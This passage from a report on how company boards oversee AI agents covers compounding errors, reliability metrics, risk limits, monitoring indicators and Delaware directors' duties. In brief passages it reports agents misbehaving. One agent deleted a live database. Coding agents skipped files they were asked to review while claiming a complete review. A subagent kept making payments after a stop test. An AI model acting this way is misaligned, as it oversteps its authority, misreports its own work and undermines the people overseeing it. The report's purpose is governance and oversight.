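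The "four times" figure is an assumption, and the same arithmetic gives a different result for the best models. The three strongest models succeeded on 93% or 94% of the shortest tasks. The baseline therefore predicts that they would succeed on 74% to 78% of the third group, but they succeeded on 79% to 85%. Khanal and colleagues also stopped any run that had read more than 120,000 tokens, the small units of text that models process. Long tasks are more likely to hit that limit, so the limit may account for some of the measured decline.

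Both studies need a measure of task length, and the time a task takes a person is a rough one. Khanal and colleagues found that document tasks which take a person 45 to 60 minutes could need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same length needed 15 to 25. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average score, with credit for partial success, barely fell for document work, from 0.74 to 0.71, but halved for software, from 0.90 to 0.44. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks which take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks which take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily.

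So the baseline sometimes overestimates reliability and sometimes underestimates it, and nobody can yet predict which. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict how reliable agents will be on such tasks. The manufacturer can use *p*ᴺ to estimate roughly how often a longer task might fail, but it should not use a success rate from ten-step trials to approve a 100-step job.

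### Dividing the work among several agents

Long tasks can be split among a group of agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 260 configurations of model, task and group design. It compared a single agent with four kinds of group on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, office work and software. Every configuration had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget.

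Kim and colleagues found that errors grew 17.2-fold in groups of independent agents, which work separately until the system combines their results, and 4.4-fold in groups with a lead agent that checks the others' work. They measured this amplification on execution traces, the step-by-step records of what the agents did, and not on final outcomes, so the first figure does not mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent.

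The outcomes were much closer. On average, a single agent succeeded 46.6% of the time and independent agents 37.0%, so their failure rates were 53.4% and 63.0%, a ratio of about 1.2. A failure rate of 53.4% could not rise 17-fold. Once Kim and colleagues controlled for other factors, their amplification measure did not significantly predict performance. A board that sees the 17.2 figure in a vendor's presentation or a consultant's report should ask for the outcome figures.

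The best arrangement of agents depends on the task. In financial analysis, which agents can divide into separate parts, a group with a lead agent scored 81% higher than a single agent. In a planning task where each step depended on the one before, every kind of group scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Adding agents also tended to worsen results when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Each group had the same total computing budget as a single agent, so a company willing to pay for more computing might see better results.

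For the month-end job, this suggests that separate agents could prepare each subsidiary's figures and one agent could combine them. This is tentative, because the statistical model by Kim and colleagues explains about 37% of the variation in performance. It was better at picking the best design, doing so for 87% of the configurations they held back to test it.

### Will better models solve the problem?

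For any fixed task, the compounding that comes from errors at each step largely fades as models make fewer of them. Raising the success rate of each step from 99% to 99.9% lets the agent take ten times as many steps before its chance of completing the task drops below one half.

METR's measurements show how quickly this is happening. METR pays skilled people to do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each agent on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the time people needed. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts it will succeed 80% of the time. Both horizons measure task difficulty and don't measure how long the agent can run unattended.

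*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts that tracks METR's results, reports that METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes for a 50% success rate and 25 minutes for 80%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the exact number literally, because the plausible range runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of METR's tasks were long enough to separate the best models, and since May 2026 METR has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on that set of tasks.

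A newer assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on those that need judgement than on coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

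The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons matters more to a company than either number. GPT-5's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes four times in five, was less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. Few companies would accept even an 80% success rate for their accounts. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks. Under the baseline formula, the 99% horizon would be 1/69 of the 50% horizon, or about ten minutes for a model with a 12-hour horizon. That may be an overestimate, because the same formula predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes for GPT-5, and the measured figure was 25.

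The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR (2026) estimates that the 50% horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

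If an agent now succeeds at a task half the time and its horizon keeps doubling every 196 days, then under the baseline its success rate rises to 71% after one doubling, 84% after two and 92% after three. It reaches 99% after slightly more than six doublings, or about three years and three months. With a doubling time of four months, the figure Newsroom America gives, reaching 99% takes about two years. Compounding failures on that task therefore become less of a problem over time, but the company still has to manage them in the meantime.

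When a better model arrives, companies also tend to give the agent longer tasks instead of keeping it on the same ones and having fewer failures. If tasks grow as fast as the horizon, the failure rate stays the same, but each failure wastes more work and has had longer to spread. The manufacturer's board could ask management to lengthen an agent's tasks only after the agent has met a target on its current ones.

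The objection is also weaker because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, which much office work does not. Hong found that even the newest models, when given Epoch AI's own work, fell short of the company's standard for employees. Some failures also come from the task rather than from random slips. Among tasks about as long as its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. Running the agent again will not help with tasks it always fails, so the company needs a person or another method for them.

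### When one agent's record is another's input

Errors keep compounding after a run ends. Suppose the agent that records deliveries enters 1,200 valves when 120 arrived. The purchasing agent cancels the next order because the records show plenty of stock. The planning agent schedules production that needs valves the company does not have, and the sales agent promises delivery dates based on that schedule. The month-end agent values the stock at $45 a valve, overstating it by $48,600, and the overstated value goes to the lenders.

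Only the first agent made a mistake. The other four correctly processed the record they were given, and a report on each agent's accuracy would show four good results and one small error. The agents probably belong to different departments, so possibly no manager below the chief executive is responsible for the whole chain. People pass on wrong figures too, but a purchasing clerk who walks past the shelves might notice that they hold 1,080 fewer valves than the record shows.

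Whether such an error spreads or dies out depends on two things. Let *k* be the number of new records that other agents create from each record, and *d* the share of wrong ones that checks catch. Each wrong record then produces, on average,

*k*(1 − *d*)

more wrong records. If this is above 1, the error multiplies with each handoff, and if it is below 1, it tends to die out. With *k* = 3 and no checks, one wrong entry leads to 3 more, then 9, then 27, or 39 after three handoffs. If checks catch 80%, the expected total is only about 1.2.

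Agents will not reliably provide those checks just by reading carefully. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test in which agents flagged an explicit error from a tool in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. The stock count of 1,200 valves is a plausible value. If each wrong record would otherwise produce three more (*k* = 3) and agents catch 59% of those (*d* = 59%), each still produces about 1.2 more, so the error keeps growing.

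How the agents are connected also matters. The same study cites an experiment in which researchers planted faults in the messages between agents, over 29,000 runs. Agents working in a chain or a hierarchy completed only about 3% of tasks despite the faults. Agents that could all communicate directly completed 53%, because the correct information could still reach them by another route. In 21% of the failures, nothing immediately appeared wrong. Because the researchers created the faults, the experiment shows how errors spread but not how often they occur in a company.

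A failure of this kind occurred when Stripe billed customers who were missing from PocketOS's restored database. Stripe's system was working correctly, but it could not detect that another company's records had changed.

### Breaking the chain

The most direct remedy is to check work partway through. The 100-step task with 99% success at each step succeeds 37% of the time without checks. Suppose the company divides it into ten stages of ten steps, a check at the end of each stage catches 90% of faulty ones, and the agent redoes any stage that fails its check. The whole task then succeeds about 90% of the time, for roughly 9% more work plus the checks themselves. This assumes that the checks never reject good work and that a repeat attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If an agent keeps failing the same stage, the company should have a person take over that stage.

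A check has to look at something the agent did not use. The Villanova study estimates from the run records that an independent judge that read the neglected evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the failed runs, though nobody reran the agents with a judge in place. A second agent that reads only the first one's summary would add little, and it may share the first one's blind spots, as the last section explained. It may also skip part of the review. The study cites a test in which coding agents skipped some of the files they had to review in 68% of runs, and in most of those runs they claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. The manufacturer should therefore require a checker to list the documents it opened, and should compare that list with the system's log.

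Rechecking facts against the source system takes fewer resources, and ordinary software can often do it. Before the purchasing agent cancels an order, the system could compare the stock record with the supplier's delivery note or the scanner log at the warehouse door. According to the study, such rechecking could have reached the error in 43% of the failed runs. It works best just before an action that is hard to undo, because a fact that was right at the start of a long run may have changed since.

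It also helps to store every fact with its source. Barring agents from saving a figure without a source would keep out many invented ones, and the study rates this as the most direct remedy in more runs than any other. That label has to stay with the fact at each handoff. If one agent writes "1,200 valves, not yet counted" and the next shortens it to "1,200 valves", later agents won't see the warning.

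In 13 of the 95 runs, the trouble started before any work had been done, mostly because a managing agent gave its group a garbled version of the task. Every later agent could then do its job well and still answer the wrong question. If the original instruction and the criteria for success are fixed at the start and visible to every agent and checker, later agents can check their work against them.

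Reversible steps leave more time for recovery, which in the model means a lower *b*. The month-end agent could post its corrections as drafts until a check has passed, and the purchasing agent could suspend an order for a day before cancelling it. Restoring an earlier copy of the agent's own working state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan or the instructions, so the agent would have repeated it.

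Retrying payments needs particular care. If the bank's confirmation gets lost, an agent may assume the payment failed and send it again. In one test the study cites, simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the action 53% of the time. The usual remedy is to give each payment a unique reference, so the bank ignores a second request with the same one. In another test, this cut duplicates from 28% to 4%.

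Once someone finds the 1,200 valves, staff have to correct the stock record, reinstate the order, change the production schedule, call the customers and send the lenders a new figure. They can do this quickly if the company's systems log which agents used the wrong entry and what they did with it. Without that log, staff have to search every system that might have read the entry, while the agents keep working from the wrong number.

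## What a board should monitor

The manufacturer's directors will never read the logs that link a wrong stock count to the orders and schedules based on it, so the board has to decide in advance what management's quarterly report on agents should contain. The board also needs a list of the agents in use and a set of limits to compare the report's figures with.

### The agent inventory

An agent inventory is a register of every agent the company uses, listing each one's owner, purpose, permissions and limits. The entry for an invoice agent might name the head of accounts payable as its owner, list the systems it can read and change, and give the largest payment it may make without human approval. The entry should also record which model the agent runs on, who can stop the agent and what would replace it.

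Evans and colleagues suggest classifying each agent by what it does, how predictable it is, how controlled its environment is, which systems and data it can access, and how independently it acts. They want management to reassess an agent when any of these changes materially. For example, if the invoice agent gained access to payroll, its classification would no longer be valid.

A register of agents that staff fill in by hand soon goes out of date. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, recommends issuing all agents' identities and permissions from one central system and tying each identity to an accountable person. An unregistered agent then has no login of its own, but it could still use an employee's, so the company also has to search for unregistered agents.

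Sharma calls this search a "shadow agent audit" and thinks agents that staff build informally are a greater risk than vendors' AI. KPMG also wants management to know where vendors are using agents. The manufacturer needs to look for both kinds, since either could change a supplier's record. It could check the bills from AI model providers, the settings in its existing software, and any employee account with activity much faster than a person could manage.

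### Risk appetite as limits

The board should express its risk appetite as limits, so that engineers can build them into an agent's permissions and directors can check whether the company has kept to them. Many risk statements use wording like "the company has a low appetite for operational risk from AI", which is too vague for either purpose.

| Kind of limit | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Value per action | It may pay up to $10,000 alone. A person approves anything larger. |
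| Irreversible actions | It may pay suppliers no more than $1.25 million an hour in total. |
| Systems reached | It can read orders and warehouse records, and write to the ledger and the payment system. It cannot open payroll or edit suppliers' bank details. |
| Decisions reserved for people | First payments to new or changed accounts, payments above $250,000, permanent deletions, and changes to an agent's own permissions |
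| Loss from a single fault | $50,000 |

Singapore's framework includes case studies of companies that set such limits. Dayos, which sells AI automation, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

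Terminal 3, a data privacy company, sets new limits for its payroll agent every month. Before each run, the human resources director specifies which employees' records the agent may use and the most it may pay out in total, and the company's hardware blocks anything outside those limits. Because the agent's authority expires, someone has to reconsider it each month.

### Why average success is a poor indicator

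Management will probably want to report that the invoice agent gets 99.8% of payments right. At 10,000 payments a day, that leaves 20 wrong ones. The success rate is the same whether those are 20 overpayments of a dollar or 20 payments of $10,000 to a fraudster. It also does not show whether the agent fails on the same kind of invoice every time.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to divide reliability into four dimensions:

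- Consistency is whether an agent that repeats a task gets the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost.
- Robustness is how much of its accuracy survives when a tool fails, data arrives in a new format or someone rewords the instruction.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results, and is higher for the tasks it gets right.
- Safety is how rarely the agent breaks its rules, and how little harm it does when it breaks them.

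To measure the consistency of outcomes, they run each of *T* tasks several times and calculate

outcome consistency = (1/*T*) × Σ(2*p*ₜ − 1)²

where *p*ₜ is the share of runs on task *t* that succeed. A task adds 1 to the sum if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Suppose an agent always handles domestic invoices correctly, always fails on foreign ones, and one invoice in five is foreign. Its success rate is 80% and its consistency is 1. A second agent has an 80% chance of success on every invoice, so its consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. The company can send foreign invoices to a clerk and rely on the first agent for the rest, but it can't divide the work this way for the second agent, which is equally likely to fail on any invoice. An agent that always fails also has a consistency of 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success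 rate.

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a rule breach and the average severity of breaches. An agent that commits a breach of the highest severity in 1% of its tasks still scores 0.99, but at the manufacturer that rate would mean 100 such breaches a day. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall average and treat any decline in it as a separate constraint.

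Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks, running each task five times. Newer models were much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall, with reliability rising moderately in customer service and barely at all on the general tasks. Most agents coped well with simulated technical faults, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instruction. In customer service, the most common rule breach was a wrong charge or refund.

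The tasks are few, each set was run with only one scaffold, and an AI model judged the safety breaches. The models tested are also older than the best now available.

A newer test covers those models but uses simple questions instead of agents' work. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four similar versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. With four tries at each version, the chance of getting all 16 answers right averaged only 86%.

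If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 right 61% of the time. The models did better because their errors clustered on particular questions. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

These percentages don't predict how well an agent will handle invoices, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had failed. People also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly. But 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images, which matters to a company whose suppliers send scanned invoices.

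The newest models seem to be getting more consistent. The chance of 16 right answers rose from 50% with Claude Fable 5.1 to 74% with 5.2. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but no current agent is close to perfect accuracy on realistic work. Until one is, management should report the success rate for each type of invoice and the value of the errors.

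### What a clean record proves

Management may also report that an agent has had no failures, which proves less than most people expect. If an agent fails with probability *p* on each task, the chance of no failures in *n* independent tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly

95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above the bound, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

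| Checked payments with no errors | Failure rate could still be as high as | Wrong payments a day, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 1 |

A trial of 300 clean runs therefore cannot show that the agent's failure rate is much below 1%, the rate that would cost the manufacturer $200,000 a day. That 1% is a worst case, and the true rate may be far lower. A single failure in the 300 runs would raise the worst case to about 1.6%.

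In this rule, *n* includes only payments that someone has checked. If the manufacturer pays 10,000 invoices in a day, checks 500 at random and finds no errors, *n* is 500. The rule also assumes that the tasks are independent and resemble future work. If only ten of the 300 test invoices involved a new bank account, the agent could still be failing on 26% of such invoices. The count should start again when the supplier replaces the model.

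The company will never have enough failure-free runs to show that an agent is safe from rare and serious failures. To show with 95% confidence that an agent deletes a live database less than once in a million tasks, it would need three million tasks without a deletion. For these failures, the board has to rely on limits to what the agent can do and on indicators that change before a loss occurs.

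### Eight indicators

The thresholds below are starting points for the manufacturer, which should revise them once it has a few quarters of data.

| Indicator and formula | Source | Warning threshold | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory coverage: fully registered agents ÷ all agents found | The register, compared with logins, bills and software settings | Below 95%, or any unregistered agent that can pay or delete | A weak search finds few unregistered agents, so coverage looks high |
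| Actions outside authority: completed breaches of a limit, with blocked attempts counted separately | Payment system and access logs | Any completed breach, or twice as many blocked attempts as last quarter | Software detects only breaches of limits that someone has programmed |
| Human override rate: requests that people reject or change ÷ requests they review | Approval system | Below 1% or above 5%, or fewer than 80% of planted errors caught | A low rate can mean a good agent or careless reviewers |
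| Time to detect and time to stop: first wrong action to discovery, and discovery to last wrong action | Trajectories and bank records | More than six hours in total for the worst fault | It leaves out faults that nobody has found |
| Share of irreversible actions: changes the company cannot undo alone ÷ all changes the agent makes | Logs of every system the agent uses | A rise of five percentage points, or any new kind | Extra harmless actions lower the share even if the number of irreversible ones stays the same |
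| Near misses: errors that could have caused a serious loss but did not | Reports from staff and suppliers | Any that could have cost over $50,000, or an unexplained fall of a third | More reports may only mean that staff are more willing to report |
| Repeat failures: failures from a cause already recorded as fixed ÷ all failures | Incident log | Any | A narrow definition of "cause" makes every failure look new |
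| Stop tests: tests passed ÷ tests due | Records of drills | Any failed or missed test | Staff may have had advance notice |

The override rate is the hardest of these to interpret. IMDA recommends tracking it, along with how long reviewers take, and warns that a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. If reviewers never reject good requests, the override rate is the agent's error rate times the share of errors that reviewers catch. If an agent gets 2% of requests wrong and reviewers catch half the errors, the override rate is 1%. It is also 1% if the agent gets 5% wrong and reviewers catch a fifth of the errors, but then four times as many errors get through. The company can distinguish the two cases by planting a known number of errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

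Average detection times can also mislead, because they leave out faults that nobody has found yet. Suppose the company finds one fault after an hour and another after two, while a third goes unnoticed for 60 days. The average in a quarterly report is 1.5 hours if the report is written before the third fault is found, and 481 hours if it is written afterward. The board should therefore see the worst case and the results of drills as well as the average.

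Rabanser and colleagues give an example of a near miss. An airline's agent changes a booking without verifying the caller's identity, because the caller has volunteered the booking reference. The caller is the account holder, so no harm follows, but someone who guessed a reference could also get through. A company that counts only losses will not learn about this weakness until a fraudster exploits it.

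When counting repeat failures, the company should group causes broadly. Under narrow categories, Knight Capital's losses in 2011 and 2012 would be counted as unrelated, although both came from unintended orders that no control blocked.

### What goes in the regular report, and what can't wait

Sanatkumar wants boards to monitor new "lead and lag indicators" of agents' activity. Leading indicators, which can change before a loss, include inventory coverage, blocked attempts, the override rate, the share of irreversible actions, near misses and stop tests. Lagging indicators, which record what has already gone wrong, include completed breaches, repeat failures and the time the company took to detect and stop real faults.

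Leading indicators give the board time to act, but they can raise false alarms. Lagging indicators are harder to dispute, but for rare failures they may stay at zero until a very large loss occurs. All eight indicators belong in the regular report.

Some events should reach directors at once:

- An agent completes an action that the board reserved for people.
- A single fault has cost more than $50,000, or still could.
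- An agent that can pay or delete fails to stop when someone tries to stop it, even in a test.
- Staff find an unregistered agent with access to payments.

At the manufacturer, management could tell the chair of the audit committee within a day, and the chair could decide whether to call the other directors. Staff should stop the agent first and not wait for the chair's reply.

### A one-page report on the invoice agent

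The report below is invented. It covers 90 days, in which the agent made 900,000 payments worth $1.8 billion. The head of accounts payable is responsible for the agent. Its supplier replaced the model halfway through the period. Staff checked 45,000 payments at random and found 90 wrong, or 0.2%, the same rate as last quarter. Of the 90 errors, 81 were for less than $50.

| Indicator | This quarter | Last quarter | Warning? | Management's comment |
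|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory coverage (whole company) | 46 of 50 agents (92%) | 44 of 45 (98%) | Yes | Four agents arrived in software updates. None can pay or delete. |
| Actions outside authority | 0 completed, 212 blocked | 0 completed, 96 blocked | Yes | Most were attempts to edit bank details after the model changed. |
| Override rate | 0.6%, with 31 of 50 planted errors caught | 1.8%, with 41 of 50 caught | Yes | Reviewers have had more requests per shift. |
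| Worst time to detect and stop | 5 h 10 min + 20 min | 2 h + 15 min | No | Duplicate supplier records caused wrong payments of $46,000. |
| Share of irreversible actions | 30% | 30% | No | These are payments and emails to suppliers. |
| Near misses | 38 | 61 | Yes | No explanation yet. |
| Repeat failures | 1 of 6 | 0 of 5 | Yes | Duplicate records also caused a loss last year. |
| Stop tests | 2 of 3 passed | 3 of 3 passed | Yes, reported at the time | A subagent kept paying for 11 minutes. It has since passed a retest. |

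Decision requested: raise the amount the agent may pay alone from $10,000 to $25,000.

Apart from the success rate, which has not changed, the page gives the committee good reasons to refuse for now. The new model attempts forbidden actions more often, and the reviewers meant to catch its mistakes now miss more than a third of the planted ones. The duplicate records came close to the $50,000 limit, and management had recorded that problem as fixed. If the committee saw only the success rate, it might well agree.

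Near misses fell while blocked attempts more than doubled, which may mean that staff have stopped reporting near misses. A director could ask management whether this has happened and what evidence it will bring when it next requests a higher limit.

### What published guidance asks boards to do

Boards have few examples to follow when deciding what to monitor. McKinsey's *The board's role in managing emerging AI risks*, based on a panel with an American association of directors, reports that many boards are still trying to identify the right tools and metrics. The published guidance consists mostly of questions and principles.

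KPMG, IMDA, and Evans and colleagues agree on limiting what agents may do, making someone accountable for each one, and ensuring that people can stop it. They differ more on what directors themselves should do. KPMG gives boards 13 questions for management, including whether override and shutdown procedures exist and whether agents' actions leave a record that auditors can use. It also wants boards to ask whether management is investing in AI ambitiously enough.

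An Australian Institute of Company Directors article by Garaca Djurdjevic lists questions under seven headings, from accountability to the board's own skills. The most useful question is which decisions are material enough to need the board, because the answer determines how many agents the board hears about.

In an article for the World Economic Forum, Sharma tells boards to build in pause points for high-stakes actions, "audit the reward, not the route", and accept that liability stays with the company, with a named executive responsible for what each agent does. Sharma uses "reward" to mean the agent's objective. An agent told to cut purchasing costs might negotiate so hard that an essential supplier collapses, without any error showing in its logs.

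A board has good reason to examine an agent's objectives, but the steps the agent takes to meet them matter too. The agent at PocketOS had a reasonable objective and deleted a live database while pursuing it. Sharma also recommends a "synthetic subpoena" drill, in which management defends one of an agent's high-stakes decisions as if in court. Management would struggle to do that without a record of the agent's steps. Sharma is right that directors can't review thousands of small decisions, but software and sampling can cover many of them.

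Singapore's framework is the most detailed of these documents and the only one that names indicators a company could calculate, though it leaves companies to set their own thresholds. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement from the digital ministry (MDDI), describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for companies. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, the framework is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for their agents.

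The framework groups directors with chief executives and department heads, and gives them all the job of setting goals, permitted uses, limits on data and escalation procedures. A director cannot tell from this which of those tasks belong to the board.

Several of these publishers have something to sell. KPMG's paper and the guide by Evans and colleagues both end with invitations for boards to get in touch, and McKinsey also advises companies on AI. KPMG adds that it may not be allowed to provide some of its services to companies it audits. In Singapore's case studies, companies describe their own systems, and some of them sell those systems. The advice may still be sound, but neither KPMG nor Evans and colleagues show that companies that follow it have fewer failures.

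### Gaming the indicators

Rabanser and colleagues warn that people can improve a reliability score without fixing the underlying problem, which could create false confidence. People can manipulate every indicator in the manufacturer's report this way. If managers' bonuses depend on few near misses, staff will report fewer. If the override rate has to stay above 1%, reviewers can reject some harmless invoices to meet the target. A manager can shorten the reported time to detect a fault by counting from the first complaint instead of the first wrong payment.

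The manufacturer can make the indicators harder to game by having internal auditors recalculate a few figures from the original logs each quarter. The auditors should plant the errors and choose when to run the stop tests, without telling the agent's owner. The board can also check some indicators against each other, as with blocked attempts and near misses in the sample report. It should not tie bonuses to near misses at all, because the company depends on people reporting them voluntarily.

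### Too much information

A company that tracked eight indicators for each of 50 agents would have 400 figures a quarter. If each figure had a 5% chance of crossing its threshold by chance, directors would see about 20 false warnings a quarter and would probably start ignoring them. Management has a similar problem with agents' logs, which IMDA notes are so numerous that companies struggle to extract anything useful from them.

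The board needs a full page only on the few agents that could exceed its risk appetite on their own, such as one that pays suppliers or sets prices. For the others, it can review company-wide totals and any agent that has crossed a threshold. An agent that summarises meetings might never appear by name. But the company has to consider shared models and data when it decides which agents get a full page, since 30 minor agents that read the same supplier database could together cause a major loss.

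### Would the board be managing?

Some directors will object, with some justification, that override rates and stop tests are management's business. An audit committee that discussed how many invoices each reviewer handles per shift would be doing the head of accounts payable's job, with less knowledge and only a few meetings a year. It would also find it harder to criticise the result later.

The sample report requires directors only to approve the limits, check whether the company has kept to them, and decide whether the agent may have more authority. Management chooses how to fix the reviewers' workload. Boards already oversee purchasing and lending this way. Sanatkumar similarly argues that directors need to understand the implications and boundaries of the company's choices but not every technical detail.

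A board may need to monitor agents more closely for a while when the company first gives them real authority. Evans and colleagues expect boards to need more involvement in the short term. The manufacturer's audit committee could review the invoice agent monthly for its first two quarters, and move to quarterly reports once the agent has stayed within its limits and passed its stop tests.

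## What the law requires of directors

Suppose the manufacturer's audit committee discusses the six warnings in its report on the invoice agent, then raises the agent's limit to $25,000 anyway. Over the next month the agent pays $8 million to a fraudster. The shareholders would have a fair complaint, but if they sued the directors in Delaware they would very probably lose. Courts there are lenient toward directors who make bad decisions, though less so toward directors who neglect their duties.

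The law of the state where an American company is incorporated sets its directors' duties, and most of the largest companies are incorporated in Delaware. Delaware law requires directors to inform themselves and decide carefully (the duty of care) and to act honestly in the company's interests (the duty of loyalty).

### The business judgment rule

Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors made a decision loyally, in good faith and on an informed basis. Unless a shareholder overturns one of those presumptions, the court will not consider whether the decision was good. The rule guards against hindsight, because a judge sees a decision only after it has gone wrong, when the risk looks more obvious than it did at the time. Directors would also take too few risks if they had to pay for every honest one that failed.

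The business judgment rule protects directors' decisions, including a conscious decision to do nothing, but it doesn't protect directors who never considered the matter. This is a problem for boards that oversee AI agents, because a vendor can change a default setting and give an agent authority that nobody at the company decided to give it.

Directors rarely pay damages, even when they have been careless. Delaware allows a company's charter to waive damages for breaches of the duty of care, and most large companies have such a waiver. The waiver cannot cover disloyalty or bad faith, so a shareholder who sues over poor oversight normally has to prove one of those.

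### The duty of oversight

In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors need not set up a system to look for wrongdoing unless they already had reason to suspect some. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, took a stricter view in 1996. The case concerned Caremark, a healthcare company whose employees had committed offences that cost it about $250 million. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate reporting system. He added that only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would make them liable. Lawyers still call suits that allege such a failure Caremark claims.

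In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court set out two routes to liability:

1. The directors completely failed to set up any reporting system or controls.
2. They set up a system but consciously failed to monitor it, and so did not learn of problems that needed their attention.

Both routes require that the directors knew they were not doing their duty. The court classed this as disloyalty, so a company's charter cannot waive liability for it. Gross negligence, which in Delaware company law means something close to recklessness, is not enough, as the judge Morgan Zurn explained in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026). In *Stone*, the bank had paid $50 million because employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The shareholders still lost, because the bank had a reporting system and nothing showed that the directors had ignored it.

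For years almost every Caremark claim failed. Then the Delaware Supreme Court, in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), revived a suit against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* reports that the board allegedly had no food safety committee, no regular time for the subject at meetings, and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers reported on operations, but an analysis on JD Supra explains that they chose whether to include food safety. The company pointed to its compliance with food regulations, but the court replied that this did not show that the board itself was monitoring safety, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects*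 (2019).

Courts call a risk that could destroy the business "mission critical". The test is still whether the directors acted in bad faith, but a judge will more readily infer bad faith if the board has no system for overseeing that risk.

An oversight claim belongs to the company, so shareholders bring it on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, and any damages go to the company. They must either ask the board to sue or show, with specific facts, that a majority of directors could not fairly decide whether to sue because they face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. Most suits end at this stage. Shareholders look for those facts by using their legal right to inspect company records, so the manufacturer's one-page report could well become an exhibit.

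### Boeing, twice

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after new software that relied on a single faulty sensor pushed each plane down. In *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Zurn (2021) allowed the shareholders' oversight claim against the directors to go ahead on both grounds. According to the complaint, none of the board's five committees was responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX from the plane's development to its grounding. The red flags the board allegedly mishandled included media reports about the crashes (A&O Shearman, *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds Alleged Safety-Related Caremark Claims*, 2021).

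Boeing's directors settled, and the company received $237.5 million. The company also agreed to create a board committee for aerospace safety, put at least three directors with relevant expertise on the board, and separate the roles of chair and chief executive.

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts for a repair and not put them back. Eight people had minor injuries. Shareholders sued again, but by then Boeing's board was discussing safety at every meeting, and its safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. In their complaint, the shareholders included 95 pages of reports that the directors had received, and they treated nearly all of these reports as red flags.

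On 13 August 2026 Zurn dismissed the suit. A red flag, the judge wrote, must warn that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm, so clearly that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. The harm that follows must also resemble what the flag warned of. The shareholders' examples failed for several reasons:

- Some described business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce after the pandemic.
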